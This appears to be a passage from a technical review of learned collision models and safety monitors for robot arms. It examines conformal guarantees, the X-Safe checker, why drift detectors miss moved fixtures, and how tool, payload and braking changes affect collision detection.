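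A shift-robust form of conformal prediction allows for a difference of known size between calibration and operating conditions. It measures this difference by total-variation distance, d, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two conditions. The engineer sets the margin at the (1 − γ + d) quantile of the calibration scores instead of the (1 − γ) quantile. This larger margin fails with probability at most γ − d under calibration conditions, and the shift can add at most d, so the probability of failure in operation is at most γ.

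For a 5% failure rate and a shift of 3%, this means using the 98% quantile. If the shift reaches 5%, the required quantile is 100%, and no finite set of calibration scores can guarantee a margin. In general, the target failure rate γ must exceed the shift d by at least 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of calibration scores. A safety monitor with a target of 0.1% therefore loses its guarantee if the shift is even 0.1%.

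The engineer also has to know d. If an arm spends half its time in a corner that supplied 5% of the calibration poses, the distributions of poses in calibration and in use differ by at least 45 percentage points. The distributions of scores may differ much less if the model is as accurate in the corner as elsewhere, but the calibration data may contain too few corner poses to check this.

*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) bounds the shift by dividing the possible inputs into small regions. It assumes that the distribution of errors changes from one input to the next at a rate no greater than some constant L, so the shift in a region of diameter Δ is at most LΔ. Smaller regions reduce this bound but leave fewer calibration cases in each. The method achieved success rates above 99.5% for a simulated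 car among pedestrians. The guarantee applies to each time step separately and requires perfect knowledge of where the pedestrians are.

Wang and colleagues also assume that the distribution of errors for any given input stays the same. In a robot cell, this assumption would allow covariate shift but not concept shift.

In *When Environments Shift* (2026), Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues assume that the planner can observe what has changed, such as traffic density, and train a generative model to produce calibration data for the current conditions. Robust conformal prediction then covers the remaining difference between the generated data and reality, up to a chosen limit. In a simulator of moving agents, a method that kept its original calibration data led to more safety violations. They also found that the extra margin from robust conformal prediction was needed even when the generated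 data closely matched the new conditions.

### X-Safe: checking the space around the next move

*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sits between a robot arm and the learned program that controls it. The system checks the space around each proposed move with a geometric checker rather than a learned safety function.

The system starts with a small box in configuration space around the arm's current pose and tests random configurations inside it. If too many collide, the system searches for the last free point before a collision and cuts off the space beyond it with a flat boundary. It then samples again, up to 12 times. The remaining region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides. If the proposed move would leave the polytope, the system shortens the move. If no polytope passes the test within 12 attempts, the arm moves towards the middle of the latest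 one.

The guarantee has two parameters, ε and δ:

P(more than a fraction ε of the polytope's volume is in collision) ≤ δ

Beaudin and colleagues set ε to 0.02 and δ to 0.005, so the chance of getting a polytope with more than 2% of its volume in collision should be at most 0.5%. For a sequence of n moves, the bound becomes nδ. This is useful for a few moves, but the average simulated run took 1,057 steps, which makes the bound about 5 and therefore uninformative, since a probability can't exceed 1.

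The statistical test comes from Werner, Cohn and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Algorithms for Growing Collision-Free Convex Polytopes in Robot Configuration Space*. It draws M random samples and accepts the polytope if the colliding share is no more than (1 − τ)ε. The parameter τ balances the number of samples against the risk of rejecting good polytopes. The proof requires

M ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / (ετ²).

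The parameters that Beaudin and colleagues list do not meet this condition. With τ = 0.5, the formula requires 2,120 samples, but their table gives 1,024. The requirement is higher still because the test is repeated, and a bad polytope could pass by luck each time. To allow for this, the algorithm uses a stricter δ each time, which raises the requirement to 2,319 samples for the first test and 4,307 for the twelfth. X-Safe adapts the algorithm in *Superfast Configuration-Space Convex Set Computation on GPUs for Online Motion Planning* (Werner, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which does calculate the sample size from the stricter δ.

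The formula is conservative, so these numbers overstate the practical effect. With 1,024 samples, the formula supports a δ of only 7.7%. But if X-Safe applies the published threshold, it accepts a polytope when at most 10 samples collide. An exact binomial calculation shows that a polytope with 2% of its volume in collision then passes a single test about 0.8% of the time, slightly worse than the stated 0.5%. Over 12 tests, the chance of passing at least one could reach about 9%.

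A larger gap lies between the share of a polytope's volume that is in collision and the chance that the robot collides. If 2% of the volume is in collision, the chance is 2% only if the next pose is equally likely to be anywhere inside. Beaudin and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because the system takes just one move from each polytope, but a single move can still be biased. For example, a program reaching for a can moves the arm toward the part of the polytope nearest the can, and Xie and Alanwar found that undetected collisions lie close to the boundary of such regions. X-Safe partly compensates by testing extra poses around the current and proposed ones (28 for a seven-joint arm).

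The guarantee also assumes that the checker's results are correct for the real scene. For their algorithm, Werner, Cheng and colleagues explicitly assume that the checker never classifies a colliding configuration as safe and that obstacles stay still while the robot plans and carries out its motion. If the checker has a shelf in the wrong place, more samples won't reveal the error.

In 200 simulated runs with a Franka Panda arm, X-Safe cut the share of time steps in collision from 31.3% to 0.04% according to the paper's results table, or 0.02% according to its text. The arm completed its task in 66.4% of runs with X-Safe, compared with 73.3% without it. In tests on a real arm with an obstacle in its usual path, the arm hit something in all 25 runs without protection and in none of the 25 runs with X-Safe. By the binomial bound, 25 runs without a collision are still consistent with a collision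 rate of up to 11% of runs.

### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification can prove, without sampling, that a network has a stated property for every input in a range. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) gave an early example, using a small network trained to predict whether two vehicles on curved paths would collide. The network's six inputs described the vehicles' relative position and motion.

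The method works because each unit in such a network behaves in one of a few simple ways. A common type outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. Once a solver fixes the behaviour of every unit, the network becomes a set of linear equations, which standard methods can handle. There are too many combinations of behaviours to try one by one, so Ehlers's program uses linear approximations to rule out large groups of them at once. The program ends with either a counterexample or a proof that none exists.

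For each of 100 examples, Ehlers used the program to look for the largest distance, up to 0.05, by which all six inputs could change without changing the network's answer. This kind of proof shows that the answer is stable around an example, but not that it is correct. A small change in one vehicle's position can turn a near miss into a collision, so the correct answer may change where the network's answer does not. Ehlers did not try to prove that the network flags every collision. Each proof covers only a small box of inputs around its example. The inputs ranged from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, so even at maximum size the 100 boxes would fill at most 0.0025% of the input space.

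Some papers call statistical tests "verification". *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (2025) uses conformal prediction to check learned functions that are meant to certify a robot's motion as safe. The check tests the required conditions at independently sampled states, so a small share of states may still violate them after it succeeds.

A proof for the learned model f(q) would have to show that f flags every configuration in which the robot overlaps the scene. Ehlers's solver accepts conditions written as linear inequalities, but the region of colliding configurations depends on sines and cosines of the joint angles. An engineer could cover part of this region with boxes that contain only colliding configurations, then prove that f flags everything in each box. The proof would leave out the configurations next to the region's boundary, where the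 boxes don't fit and where collision models make most of their errors.

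## Moving, adding or removing a fixture

Test results, conformal margins and formal proofs all apply to the scene in which engineers collected the labels. Moving a fixture changes the correct label for some values of q (concept shift), but if a model takes only q as input, its predictions stay the same.

### A post moved by 20 degrees

Suppose a one-link arm sweeps from 0° to 180°, and a post blocks it from 55° to 65°. (A post 4 cm across and 80 cm from the pivot blocks about this much of the sweep of a bar 10 cm wide.) A model has learned the cell perfectly, so it predicts a collision only between 55° and 65°. Someone then moves the post 28 cm, so that it blocks 75° to 85° instead.

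The model still predicts a collision from 55° to 65°, where the arm is now free. It predicts no collision from 75° to 85°, where the arm now hits the post. It is right on the other 160°, so its accuracy is 160/180, or 88.9%. But it misses every real collision, so its false-safe rate has risen from zero to 100%.

A smaller move is only slightly less harmful. If the post moves only 7 cm, it blocks angles from 60° to 70°. The model detects the collisions up to 65° but misses the rest, which are half of the total. Its accuracy is still 94.4%.

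### The shift equals the share of flipped labels

The total-variation distance is the largest change in any event's probability. To calculate it for the 20° move, we treat each case as an angle paired with its correct label. The arm visits every angle as often as before, so only the labels differ. Before the move, the arm spent 20/180 of its sweep either between 55° and 65° with the label "collision" or between 75° and 85° with the label "free". Neither combination occurs after the move, so the distance is 11.1%, the share of angles whose label flipped. For any arm, the distance equals the share of cases whose label flipped, as long as the frequency of each configuration stays the same.

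This is more than the 5% failure rate of a 95% guarantee, so shift-robust conformal prediction cannot account for it. It cannot account for the 5° move either, which flips 5.6% of the labels.

The shift is larger for a guarantee on the miss rate, because engineers calibrate that guarantee on colliding configurations alone. The shift is 50% after the 5° move and 100% after the 20° move, which leaves the old and new colliding configurations with no angle in common.

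### A bound on the new false-safe errors

For an arm with any number of joints, let F₀ be the share of all poses that were false-safe in the old scene, and F₁ the share that are false-safe in the new one. Let B be the share of all poses that are newly blocked, meaning they were free in the old scene and collide in the new one.

Take any pose that is false-safe in the new scene. If it also collided in the old scene, the model was already missing it, and F₀ includes it. If it was free in the old scene, it is newly blocked, and B includes it. So

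F₁ ≤ F₀ + B.

In the one-link example, F₀ is zero and B is 10/180, or 5.6%. F₁ is also 5.6%, the most the bound allows. The false-safe rate counts only colliding poses, so we divide F₁ by the share of poses that collide in the new scene. That share is also 5.6%, which gives the 100% found above.

Accurate models usually come close to the bound. A model can catch a newly blocked pose only if it was already giving a false alarm there. If A₀ is the share of all poses that were false alarms in the old scene, then F₁ is at least B − A₀. A model with few false alarms therefore misses nearly every newly blocked pose. Jafarian and colleagues' 23 rules might catch some, but only because they already reject about 47% of free configurations.

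The bound holds for any weighting of the poses, provided the weighting is the same throughout. An engineer can therefore weight each pose by how often the arm's program visits it, which matters more than its share of uniform samples.

Estimating B requires labels from both scenes. An engineer who has a drawing of the new layout can run the same configurations through a geometric checker with each drawing and count the labels that change. With FCL, this takes little more than a minute for 150,000 configurations. If nobody has noticed that the clamp moved, there is no new drawing to compare. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) also needs labelled samples from both settings, because it estimates concept shift by comparing the labels of matched inputs.

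The changes in the table all start from the same cell, with one post blocking 55° to 65° and a perfect model of it.

| Change | Newly blocked | Newly freed | Real collisions missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second post at 75°–85° | 10° | none | half | none | 94.4% |
| Move the post to 75°–85° | 10° | 10° | all | 10° | 88.9% |
| Move the post to 60°–70° | 5° | 5° | half | 5° | 94.4% |
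| Swap it for a thicker post, 50°–70° | 10° | none | half | none | 94.4% |
| Remove the post | none | 10° | none exist | 10° | 94.4% |

The model is equally accurate after four of the five changes. In three of those cases it misses half of the collisions, but in the fourth its only error is stopping the arm where a fixture used to be.

A safety margin helps with small moves. If no point of a fixture moves by more than some distance δ, the clearance at any pose falls by at most δ, so every newly blocked pose was within δ of contact before the move. A monitor that stops the arm whenever the predicted clearance is δ or less will catch all of these poses, as long as the model does not overestimate clearance. In the example, a margin of 7 cm makthe model flag about 50° to 70°, which covers the 5° move. It does not help with the 28 cm move. No fixed margin can cover an added fixture in general,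 because someone can put it where the clearance used to be large.

### Why a small object can block many poses

The share of poses an object blocks is hard to predict from its size. One example is a tabletop with the same 4 cm post and an arm that has two links, each 50 cm long and 10 cm wide.

If the post stands 30 cm from the base, the first link hits it whenever the shoulder points within about 13.5° of it, whatever the elbow angle. These collisions alone block 27° of the shoulder's 360°, or 7.5% of all configurations. If the post stands 80 cm away, only the second link can reach it, and the post blocks roughly 1.3% of configurations. Moving a post towards the base can therefore make a learned model wrong about far more configurations than moving it the same distance near the edge of the arm's reach.

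The poses can also lie far apart in configuration space. With the post at 80 cm, the blocked region is a long, thin band. At one end the shoulder points 37° to the left of the post and the elbow bends 74° to the right, and at the other end both angles are reversed. If the post is replaced by a low clamp that the links pass over and only the tool at the tip can hit, the middle of the band disappears, leaving two separate patches, one for each way of bending the elbow. A six-joint arm such as the UR5 can often reach a given hand position and orientation in up to eight ways, so a single clamp can block eight or more separate patches.

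Das and Yip illustrate this with a three-jointed arm. Three cubes near the arm become three irregular bodies in its configuration space. An earlier paper, *Fastron* (Das, Gupta and Yip, 2017), distinguishes two cases when searching for changed labels. If an obstacle has moved a little, the changes should lie near the old boundary between free and colliding configurations, so the program searches there first. A new or fast-moving object can block poses far from any old boundary, so the program searches for those at random.

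### Why monitoring the joint angles does not help

Engineers often add a second program to check whether a model is still reliable. An out-of-distribution detector looks for inputs unlike the training data. Engineers can also monitor the model's confidence, or train several models and check whether they disagree.

None of these would react to the moved post. An arm at 80° is in a familiar position because the training data contains many samples near that angle. The old boundary is 15° away, so the model predicts with high confidence that the pose is free. Other models trained on the same cell learned from the same old labels, so they make the same prediction. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) lists this as the weak point of comparing models, which can all degrade in the same way.

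The detector, the confidence score and the measure of disagreement are fixed functions of the joint angles. The same joint angles therefore give the same readings before and after a fixture changes, and no threshold can tell the two cases apart. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) proves the equivalent result for image classifiers. When only the labelling rule changes, no test on unlabelled images can determine which rule is in force. The proof does not rule out using other information, which in a robot cell could come from scans or probe poses.

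In research on data streams, *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) calls a change in the inputs "virtual drift" and a change in the relation between inputs and labels "real drift", and notes that detecting real drift typically requires labels. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, notes that some authors also reserve "concept shift" for sudden changes. According to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), a detector without labels can still catch a mixture of virtual and real drift. Such a mixture would occur if a programmer rerouted the arm on the day the clamp moved. But the new route would trigger the alarm, and the programmer could easily assume it was the only change responsible.

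Related work tries to estimate a model's accuracy in new conditions without labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is possible for an arbitrary classifier only if the available data and assumptions determine the new labelling rule. One sufficient assumption is that the rule has not changed and the new inputs lie within the range of the old ones. For a collision model, this means assuming that the fixtures have not moved.

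Their own method picks a confidence threshold so that, on labelled data from the original conditions, the share of predictions above it equals the model's accuracy. The share above the same threshold in the new conditions is then the estimate of accuracy there. On image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But for the one-link arm, the confidences do not change when the post moves, so the estimate would stay at 100% while the true accuracy was 88.9%.

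Experiments in other fields bear this out:

- Solozobov tested four monitors on a model that scores loans, using 1.37 million loans. The monitors tracked the inputs, the scores, and the model's uncertainty and confidence. They responded when the inputs changed. When only the labels changed, every reading stayed exactly the same.
- Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, pooled uncertainty scores over 10,000 images. The pooled score detected corrupted images well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.955. When the images stayed the same and only their labels changed, the figure was 0.500, which is pure chance.
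- Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, ran a detector that sees only inputs on simulated data streams. It caught a change in the inputs within 1,000 samples and missed every change that affected only the labelling rule.

The zero in Solozobov's experiment follows from its design, since identical inputs must give identical readings. These tests show that the monitors were otherwise working. An engineer who checks such a monitor by sending the arm into unfamiliar poses will see it respond, and may wrongly conclude that it would also respond to a moved clamp.

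Sanderink's proof requires the joint distribution of all the inputs to stay the same, including how they depend on one another. A change in the order of the poses could therefore reveal that the work cell has changed, but a robot that repeats an unchanged program also repeats the order.

Detectors that use labels can find concept shift. Oda's monitor compares how labels depend on inputs before and after a possible change, and it missed none of the changes in its simulated streams. But it has to wait for the labels, and when they arrived 1,000 samples late, detection came exactly 1,000 samples later. In a robot cell without an up-to-date geometric model, the first label that reveals a false-safe error may be the collision itself. A false alarm produces no label unless someone checks why the arm stopped.

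### When a robot's base moves

Moving a robot's base changes where the whole arm is relative to everything else. For a model that takes only joint angles, this is concept shift again. Kim and Park warn that a moved base or a new obstacle can completely change the distance function, and that many methods then have to start again from data collection.

PairwiseNet and PI-UDF instead take the relative poses of links as input. If an engineer moves a base and enters its new position in the software, the model receives the correct relative poses. The links still have the same shapes, so the clearance for any given relative pose has not changed. The change is therefore a covariate shift, and the danger is that some relative poses lie outside the model's training range.

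How much a change in layout matters depends on the training data. PairwiseNet's training data covered 320 arrangements of two arms, placed 0.1 to 1.0 m apart. When Kim and Park tested it on four irregular arrangements of three or four arms, its accuracy was between 98.6% and 99.9%. To catch every collision in the test sets, it had to reject between 0.5% and 6.1% of the collision-free poses. PI-UDF's training data covered only one placement, so its false-safe rate of 6.83% applies only to that placement. Cai and Liu say that other layouts would require training on several placements, which they leave to future work.

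Because the shift is in the inputs, an out-of-distribution detector that checks the relative poses may detect it. The joint angles may look the same as before the change.

All of this depends on the software having the right base position. If a forklift bumps a pedestal and nobody remeasures it, the program keeps calculating relative poses from the old position. The model then receives the same inputs as before, although the true clearances have changed, so this is concept shift again. If the base turns by 1°, a hand 80 cm from it moves 1.4 cm.

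### Experiments with altered obstacles

Few researchers have measured what happens to a learned collision model when someone changes the obstacles without retraining it. Das and Yip simply state that a model trained on one static scene becomes invalid when the obstacles move.

The closest experiment tested a learned controller instead of a collision model. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) trained a simulated Panda arm to reach a goal behind two pillars, each 30 mm in radius. The pillars had the same nominal positions in every run but drifted by up to 15 mm. The controller received the hand's position and speed and the goal's position, but no information about the pillars, so it could learn where they stood only from penalties in training. Hao then made the pillars thicker without retraining the controller.

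One group of controllers was penalized only for touching a pillar, and a second group was also penalized for coming within 80 mm of one. The table shows the share of attempts in which the hand reached the goal without a collision, averaged over 30 training runs per group and 50 goals per run.

| Pillar radius | Penalty for contact only | Penalty for closeness as well |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mm (as trained) | 92.5% | 94.3% |
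| 35 mm | 69.3% | 94.3% |
| 40 mm | 32.9% | 94.3% |
| 45 mm | 22.8% | 94.3% |
| 50 mm | 17.2% | 93.5% |
| 55 mm | 9.5% | 89.4% |

In the original cell, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable, so a test there would not have shown which one would fail. They differed in clearance, with the first group passing the pillars at an average minimum of 9.6 mm and the second at 47.9 mm. Neither group adapted to the thicker pillars. For a given goal, the hand followed exactly the same path at every pillar radius, so each extra millimetre of radius removed a millimetre of clearance. A margin of 47.9 mm was enough for most attempts when the pillars grew by 25 mm, but it made the path about 19% longer.

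Penalizing collisions more heavily in training was a poor substitute. The first group's success rate at 55 mm was 8.8% with a contact penalty 25 times as high and 18.0% with one 50 times as high.

Hao also retrained both groups with the pillars' positions and clearances as extra inputs. The controllers trained without the penalty for closeness still collided in 58.2% of attempts at 40 mm and 83.1% at 55 mm. Hao suggests, but did not test, that the penalty for contact was too small to make a detour worthwhile. Giving a controller information about the scene did not ensure that it learned to keep clear. A conventional planner that used the pillars' positions and radius never collided at any pillar size and reached 90% of the goals.

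The experiment is limited evidence about collision models. The hand could pass through the simulated pillars, and Hao counted only the hand's collisions, not those of the rest of the arm. The pillars also grew in place, and Hao did not test a new layout. Hao says that a controller with no view of the obstacles would have no basis for avoiding them in a new layout.

Das and colleagues offer a second comparison, using Fastron, a model that updated itself throughout. On a simulated two-joint arm with 625 stored configurations, Fastron caught 98.3% of colliding configurations with one stationary obstacle. With one moving obstacle, it caught between 91.0% and 95.7%, depending on how many stored configurations it could recheck at each update. Das and colleagues suggest that the updates may have missed some changed labels.

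Models that receive the scene as input have done better with unfamiliar obstacles. *A neural signed configuration distance function for path planning of picking manipulators* reports recall above 90% for ten obstacle shapes absent from the training data. *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance* (2026) describes a controller, trained only in simulation, that used a distance field of its surroundings. When an obstacle appeared in front of the real arm partway through a movement, the arm changed course without retraining. The test compared the arm's paths with and without the obstacle, so it shows that the controller responded but not how often the arm would collide.

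## Changing the tool or the payload

The static-cell assumption covers the robot's shape, G, as well as the scene. G changes whenever someone fits a different gripper or the arm picks up an object.

A new load's weight matters as well as its shape. A steel rod and a cardboard tube of the same size make the arm collide at the same configurations, but the rod makes the arm harder to stop, and its weight can falsely trigger a contact detector. Updating the collision model with the rod's shape doesn't address either problem.

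### A 20 cm part in the gripper

Suppose a one-link arm on a tabletop is 10 cm wide and 70 cm long, including its gripper. A post 4 cm across stands 80 cm from the pivot in the 60° direction. The empty gripper clears the post by 8 cm, so a model trained on this arm correctly predicts no collision at any angle from 0° to 180°.

The gripper then picks up a part 20 cm long and 4 cm wide and holds it pointing outwards, which extends the arm's reach to 90 cm. The part hits the post whenever the post's centre is within 4 cm of the part's centreline, which happens from about 57.1° to 62.9°. The model misses all of these collisions, but its accuracy is still 96.8%.

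If the gripper holds the same part crosswise, the part sticks out only 4 cm beyond the fingertips. Its corners are then 74.7 cm from the pivot, while the post starts at 78 cm, so nothing collides. A model's input therefore needs to include how the gripper is holding the part as well as the part's size.

A large enough margin would also prevent the collisions. No point of the outward-pointing part is more than 20 cm from the bare arm, so a monitor with an accurate clearance model of the bare arm would be safe if it subtracted 20 cm from every prediction. But the monitor would then stop the arm across about 38° of its sweep, when less than 6° is actually blocked. On a real arm, the margin would also apply at the elbow, even though the part doesn't bring the elbow closer to anything.

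Changing the tool or the payload, like moving a fixture, causes concept shift for a model that takes only joint angles. But a pick-and-place robot changes shape twice in every cycle. Engineers could train one model for the empty gripper and another for the loaded one, then use the gripper's signal to switch between them. This works if the gripper always holds the same part in the same way.

### Adding the part to the geometry

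Models that work from link positions don't automatically handle a new tool or payload. PI-UDF, for example, learns a fixed set of numbers that describe each link's shape during training, so it has none for a new gripper or a held part.

A geometric checker can treat the part as one more link. It finds the part's position and orientation in two steps:

pose of part in the cell = (pose of hand in the cell) × (pose of part in the hand)

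Forward kinematics gives the first term for any q. The second term is constant unless the part slips. The checker must also delete the part from the scene when the gripper closes. Otherwise it will report a collision between the gripper and the held part.

### Tool size as an input

*Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that receives the tool's size while it runs. The user supplies a target pose for the hand, a box that encloses the tool, and one of two modes. In Engage mode, the tool may touch things, as it must when picking them up. In Protective mode, the controller treats the box as part of the robot and tries to keep it clear of everything.

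The controller also receives the joint positions and a point cloud from a depth camera. A neural network estimates which 5 cm cells of the workspace are occupied and rates the risk of a future collision from 0 to 1. The controller calculates joint angles in the conventional way when the risk is below 0.8. Above that, a second network, trained by trial and error in simulation, steers the arm away from the obstacle.

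The training varied both the obstacles and the size of the box, so a new tool within the trained range is a covariate shift for this controller, provided the user specifies the right box.

Lee and colleagues tested the controller in simulation with an obstacle in the hand's path, running 50 trials per condition. The arm never hit a stationary obstacle, although by the rule of three, 50 trials without a collision still allow a collision rate of up to about 6%. It hit an obstacle moving at 0.2 m/s in 6% of trials and one moving at 0.4 m/s in 36%. At the higher speed, a classical avoidance method that received the obstacle's exact shape and position still collided in 18% of trials, so perception was not the only difficulty.

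A larger simulated test varied the tool's shape across 20,000 ten-second episodes. In Protective mode, the arm's body collided in 0.42% of episodes, the tool box came too close to something in 1.31%, and the task succeeded in 67.3%.

During training, the box counted as "too close" if any of its eight corners was within 2.5 cm of an obstacle. This check can miss a thin obstacle. One box that Lee and colleagues used to test positioning accuracy was 35 cm long, and a narrow rod could enter the middle of its long side without coming within 17 cm of any corner.

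The depth camera records the tool as well as the obstacles, so the software has to ignore the tool's points, or the arm would try to avoid its own gripper. For comparison, Lee and colleagues built a version that deleted the robot's and tool's points before mapping the scene. When an obstacle was very close to the robot, this filter sometimes deleted the obstacle's points too, and the arm hit the obstacle. The tool box came too close in 2.26% of this version's episodes. Their own system trains the network to distinguish the tool from its surroundings. Its rate was lower, at 1.31%, which is encouraging but does not show that the network never makes the same mistake.

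### Protecting an object after a grasp

*WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) automatically adds a held object to the protected geometry. WBAG is a filter for a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of the robot's hand. The filter changes these movements as little as it can while keeping the arm clear of obstacles.

WBAG uses a smooth distance function for each robot link. At the start of a run, it reconstructs the objects on the table from depth-camera images and fits a distance function to each. When the gripper has been closed near the target object for several steps in a row, WBAG adds the object to the bodies it protects. It keeps correcting the object's pose for a short time, because objects can settle in the fingers, and then assumes the object moves rigidly with the hand. When the gripper opens, WBAG removes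 the object from the protected bodies.

The filter limits how fast the clearance H to each obstacle can shrink:

dH/dt ≥ −α(H)

Here α is an increasing function that equals zero when H is zero. The arm can approach quickly from far away, must slow down as it gets closer, and cannot reduce the clearance further once H reaches zero.

Zhen and colleagues ran 1,600 simulated episodes of 16 tabletop tasks. They counted an episode as unsafe if any object that the task didn't require the robot to touch moved more than 1 cm.

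| Protected geometry | Safe episodes | Task completed safely | Task completed unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no filter) | 21.25% | 19.00% | 39.56% |
| Hand and held object | 68.40% | 46.96% | 17.58% |
| Whole arm, without held object | 77.50% | 46.31% | 14.69% |
| Whole arm and held object | 97.38% | 59.38% | 0.68% |

Leaving the held object out of the filter raised the share of unsafe episodes from 2.6% to 22.5%. The robot completed about 60% of tasks in total with the full filter and 59% with no filter, so the full filter did not make the robot safer by stopping it from working.

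Zhen and colleagues prove that an arm that starts with enough clearance keeps it, but only while the set of protected bodies stays the same. Grasping an object adds it to that set, so the proof does not cover the moment of grasping. For example, a bottle may stand 5 mm from its neighbour. The filter does not use that distance before the grasp. Once the gripper closes, the bottle counts as part of the robot, and it is already inside the 1 cm margin that WBAG keeps around obstacles.

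The proof also assumes that the filter finds the exact closest points between bodies, but the working version searches only a limited number of points and can relax the limit when no movement satisfies it. The filter also got the list of objects involved in the task from the simulator, whereas a real robot would have to identify them.

### Heavier loads take longer to stop

A safety monitor with a perfect clearance model can still act too late if the arm is carrying more than engineers planned for. Once the brakes are on, and if they act with constant force, a joint turns through this angle before it stops:

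θ = Iω² / 2T

Here ω is the joint's speed when braking starts, I is the arm's moment of inertia about the joint, and T is the net braking torque. A load of mass m at distance r from the joint adds mr² to I. If the arm is moving downwards, the load's weight also pulls against the brakes and reduces T.

Suppose an outstretched arm is swinging downwards at 2 radians per second (about 115° per second). It has a moment of inertia of 10 kg·m², and its shoulder brake supplies 400 N·m, of which 100 N·m holds up the arm's own weight and 300 N·m slows it. The arm stops within 0.067 radians, so a hand 1 m from the shoulder travels 6.7 cm. A 10 kg load in the hand doubles the moment of inertia and leaves only about 202 N·m to slow the arm, so the hand travels 19.8 cm. A monitor that brakes at a clearance of 10 cm would stop the unloaded arm in time, but not the loaded one.

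Manufacturers publish measurements of stopping distance. Doosan Robotics' *Measurement Methods and Conditions* describes controlled stops of the base and shoulder at 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum speed, load and reach. Universal Robots' *UR10e User Manual* (2021) has separate graphs for the same three load levels at the base and shoulder, but a single graph for all loads at the elbow.

Elibot's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance* gives figures for an arm at full reach with its maximum load of 6 kg and joints moving at 180° per second. The base stopped within 0.21 radians and the shoulder within 0.60. At 1 m from the shoulder, 0.60 radians is 60 cm of travel. The shoulder was moving the arm downwards and the base was moving it horizontally, so gravity probably explains some of the difference. The figures cover only one load, so they do not show how much the load added to the stopping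 distance.

The effect of load also depends on the type of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately and leaves the brakes to stop the arm. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm under control before the power goes off. Strong enough motors can slow a heavy load as quickly as a light one. According to *Technical data*, part of the manual for Yaskawa's MH24 arm, that arm's category 1 stop does not depend on load or position. But for Omron's i4L arms, the *i4L Robots with EtherCAT User's Manual* gives category 1 distances that vary with load, speed and reach. Engineers therefore need data for their own robot and for the type of stop that the monitor triggers.

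Stopping distances can also change over time. Yaskawa's *Stopping Angle And Time At The Emergency Stop* warns that brake wear can affect category 0 stops and recommends checking the distance once a year. Doosan Robotics says that moving several joints at once can lengthen a stop.

One remedy is to slow the arm down. On the UR10e, users can set a maximum stopping distance. The controller continually calculates how far the arm would travel if it stopped, and slows the arm when that distance gets too close to the limit. The calculation presumably uses the payload the user entered, so a wrong entry could make the calculated distance too short.

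Another approach checks the whole space the arm might pass through while stopping. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* includes the tool and any attached parts in this space, which is one part of the required distance between robots and people. A long, heavy tool enlarges the space because it extends farther from the arm and increases the stopping distance.

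### When weight looks like contact

Contact detectors do not need a map of the scene, but those that compare measured joint torque or motor current with the expected value must account for the load. The robot reacts when the difference, called the residual, exceeds a threshold. *Practical Aspects of Model-Based Collision Detection* explains that the residual combines contact forces with everything the model of the arm leaves out, so an unknown load affects it too.

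Suppose a stationary arm's detector sounds an alarm when the residual is equivalent to a vertical push of more than 25 N on the hand. If the gripper picks up a 2 kg part that nobody has entered in the software, the detector registers the part's weight as a downward push of 19.6 N. Just over 5.4 N more downward force would then trigger an alarm, and ordinary vibration might be enough.

The same mistake can also hide a real collision. If the hand comes down on someone's arm, the contact pushes the hand upwards and offsets the unexplained weight. The push therefore has to reach 44.6 N before the alarm sounds, instead of the intended 25 N.

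The robot manufacturer UFACTORY advises users to update the payload and centre of mass after changing the tool, to avoid false triggers. *Collision Detection*, from a manual for ABB robots, recommends using the robot's load-identification routine to define the payload.

### Correcting a contact detector for a new load

In *Fast Payload Calibration for Sensorless Contact Estimation Using Model Pre-training*, Shan and Pham (2024) tested several corrections on a six-joint Denso arm with no built-in force sensors. They first trained a neural network to predict the unloaded arm's motor currents. They then attached a 0.83 kg load and switched on a mode in which the arm yields when pushed. The arm began to sink, although a separate force sensor showed that nothing was touching it.

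Each correction used data from a four-second movement with the new load:

- Payload identification calculates the load's mass, centre of mass and inertia from the extra motor current.
- Online retraining adjusts the original network using the new data.
- The other two corrections use networks that Shan and Pham had trained in advance with 69 different loads, recording 30 minutes of movement for each. One chooses the best match from 69 separate networks, and the other gives a single network a short description of how the new load affects the motors.

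The table shows the average error (root mean square) in the predicted current, in the controller's percentage units.

| Correction | Joint 1 | Joint 2 | Joint 3 | Joint 4 | Joint 5 | Joint 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.52 | 8.36 | 10.05 | 7.38 | 8.93 | 4.97 |
| Payload identification | 2.46 | 6.25 | 4.75 | 8.56 | 5.18 | 6.17 |
| Online retraining | 1.56 | 4.15 | 4.05 | 8.80 | 4.91 | 3.88 |
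| Best of 69 networks | 1.62 | 2.34 | 2.26 | 5.82 | 2.75 | 2.32 |
| One network for all loads | 1.32 | 2.09 | 1.97 | 4.03 | 2.16 | 2.87 |

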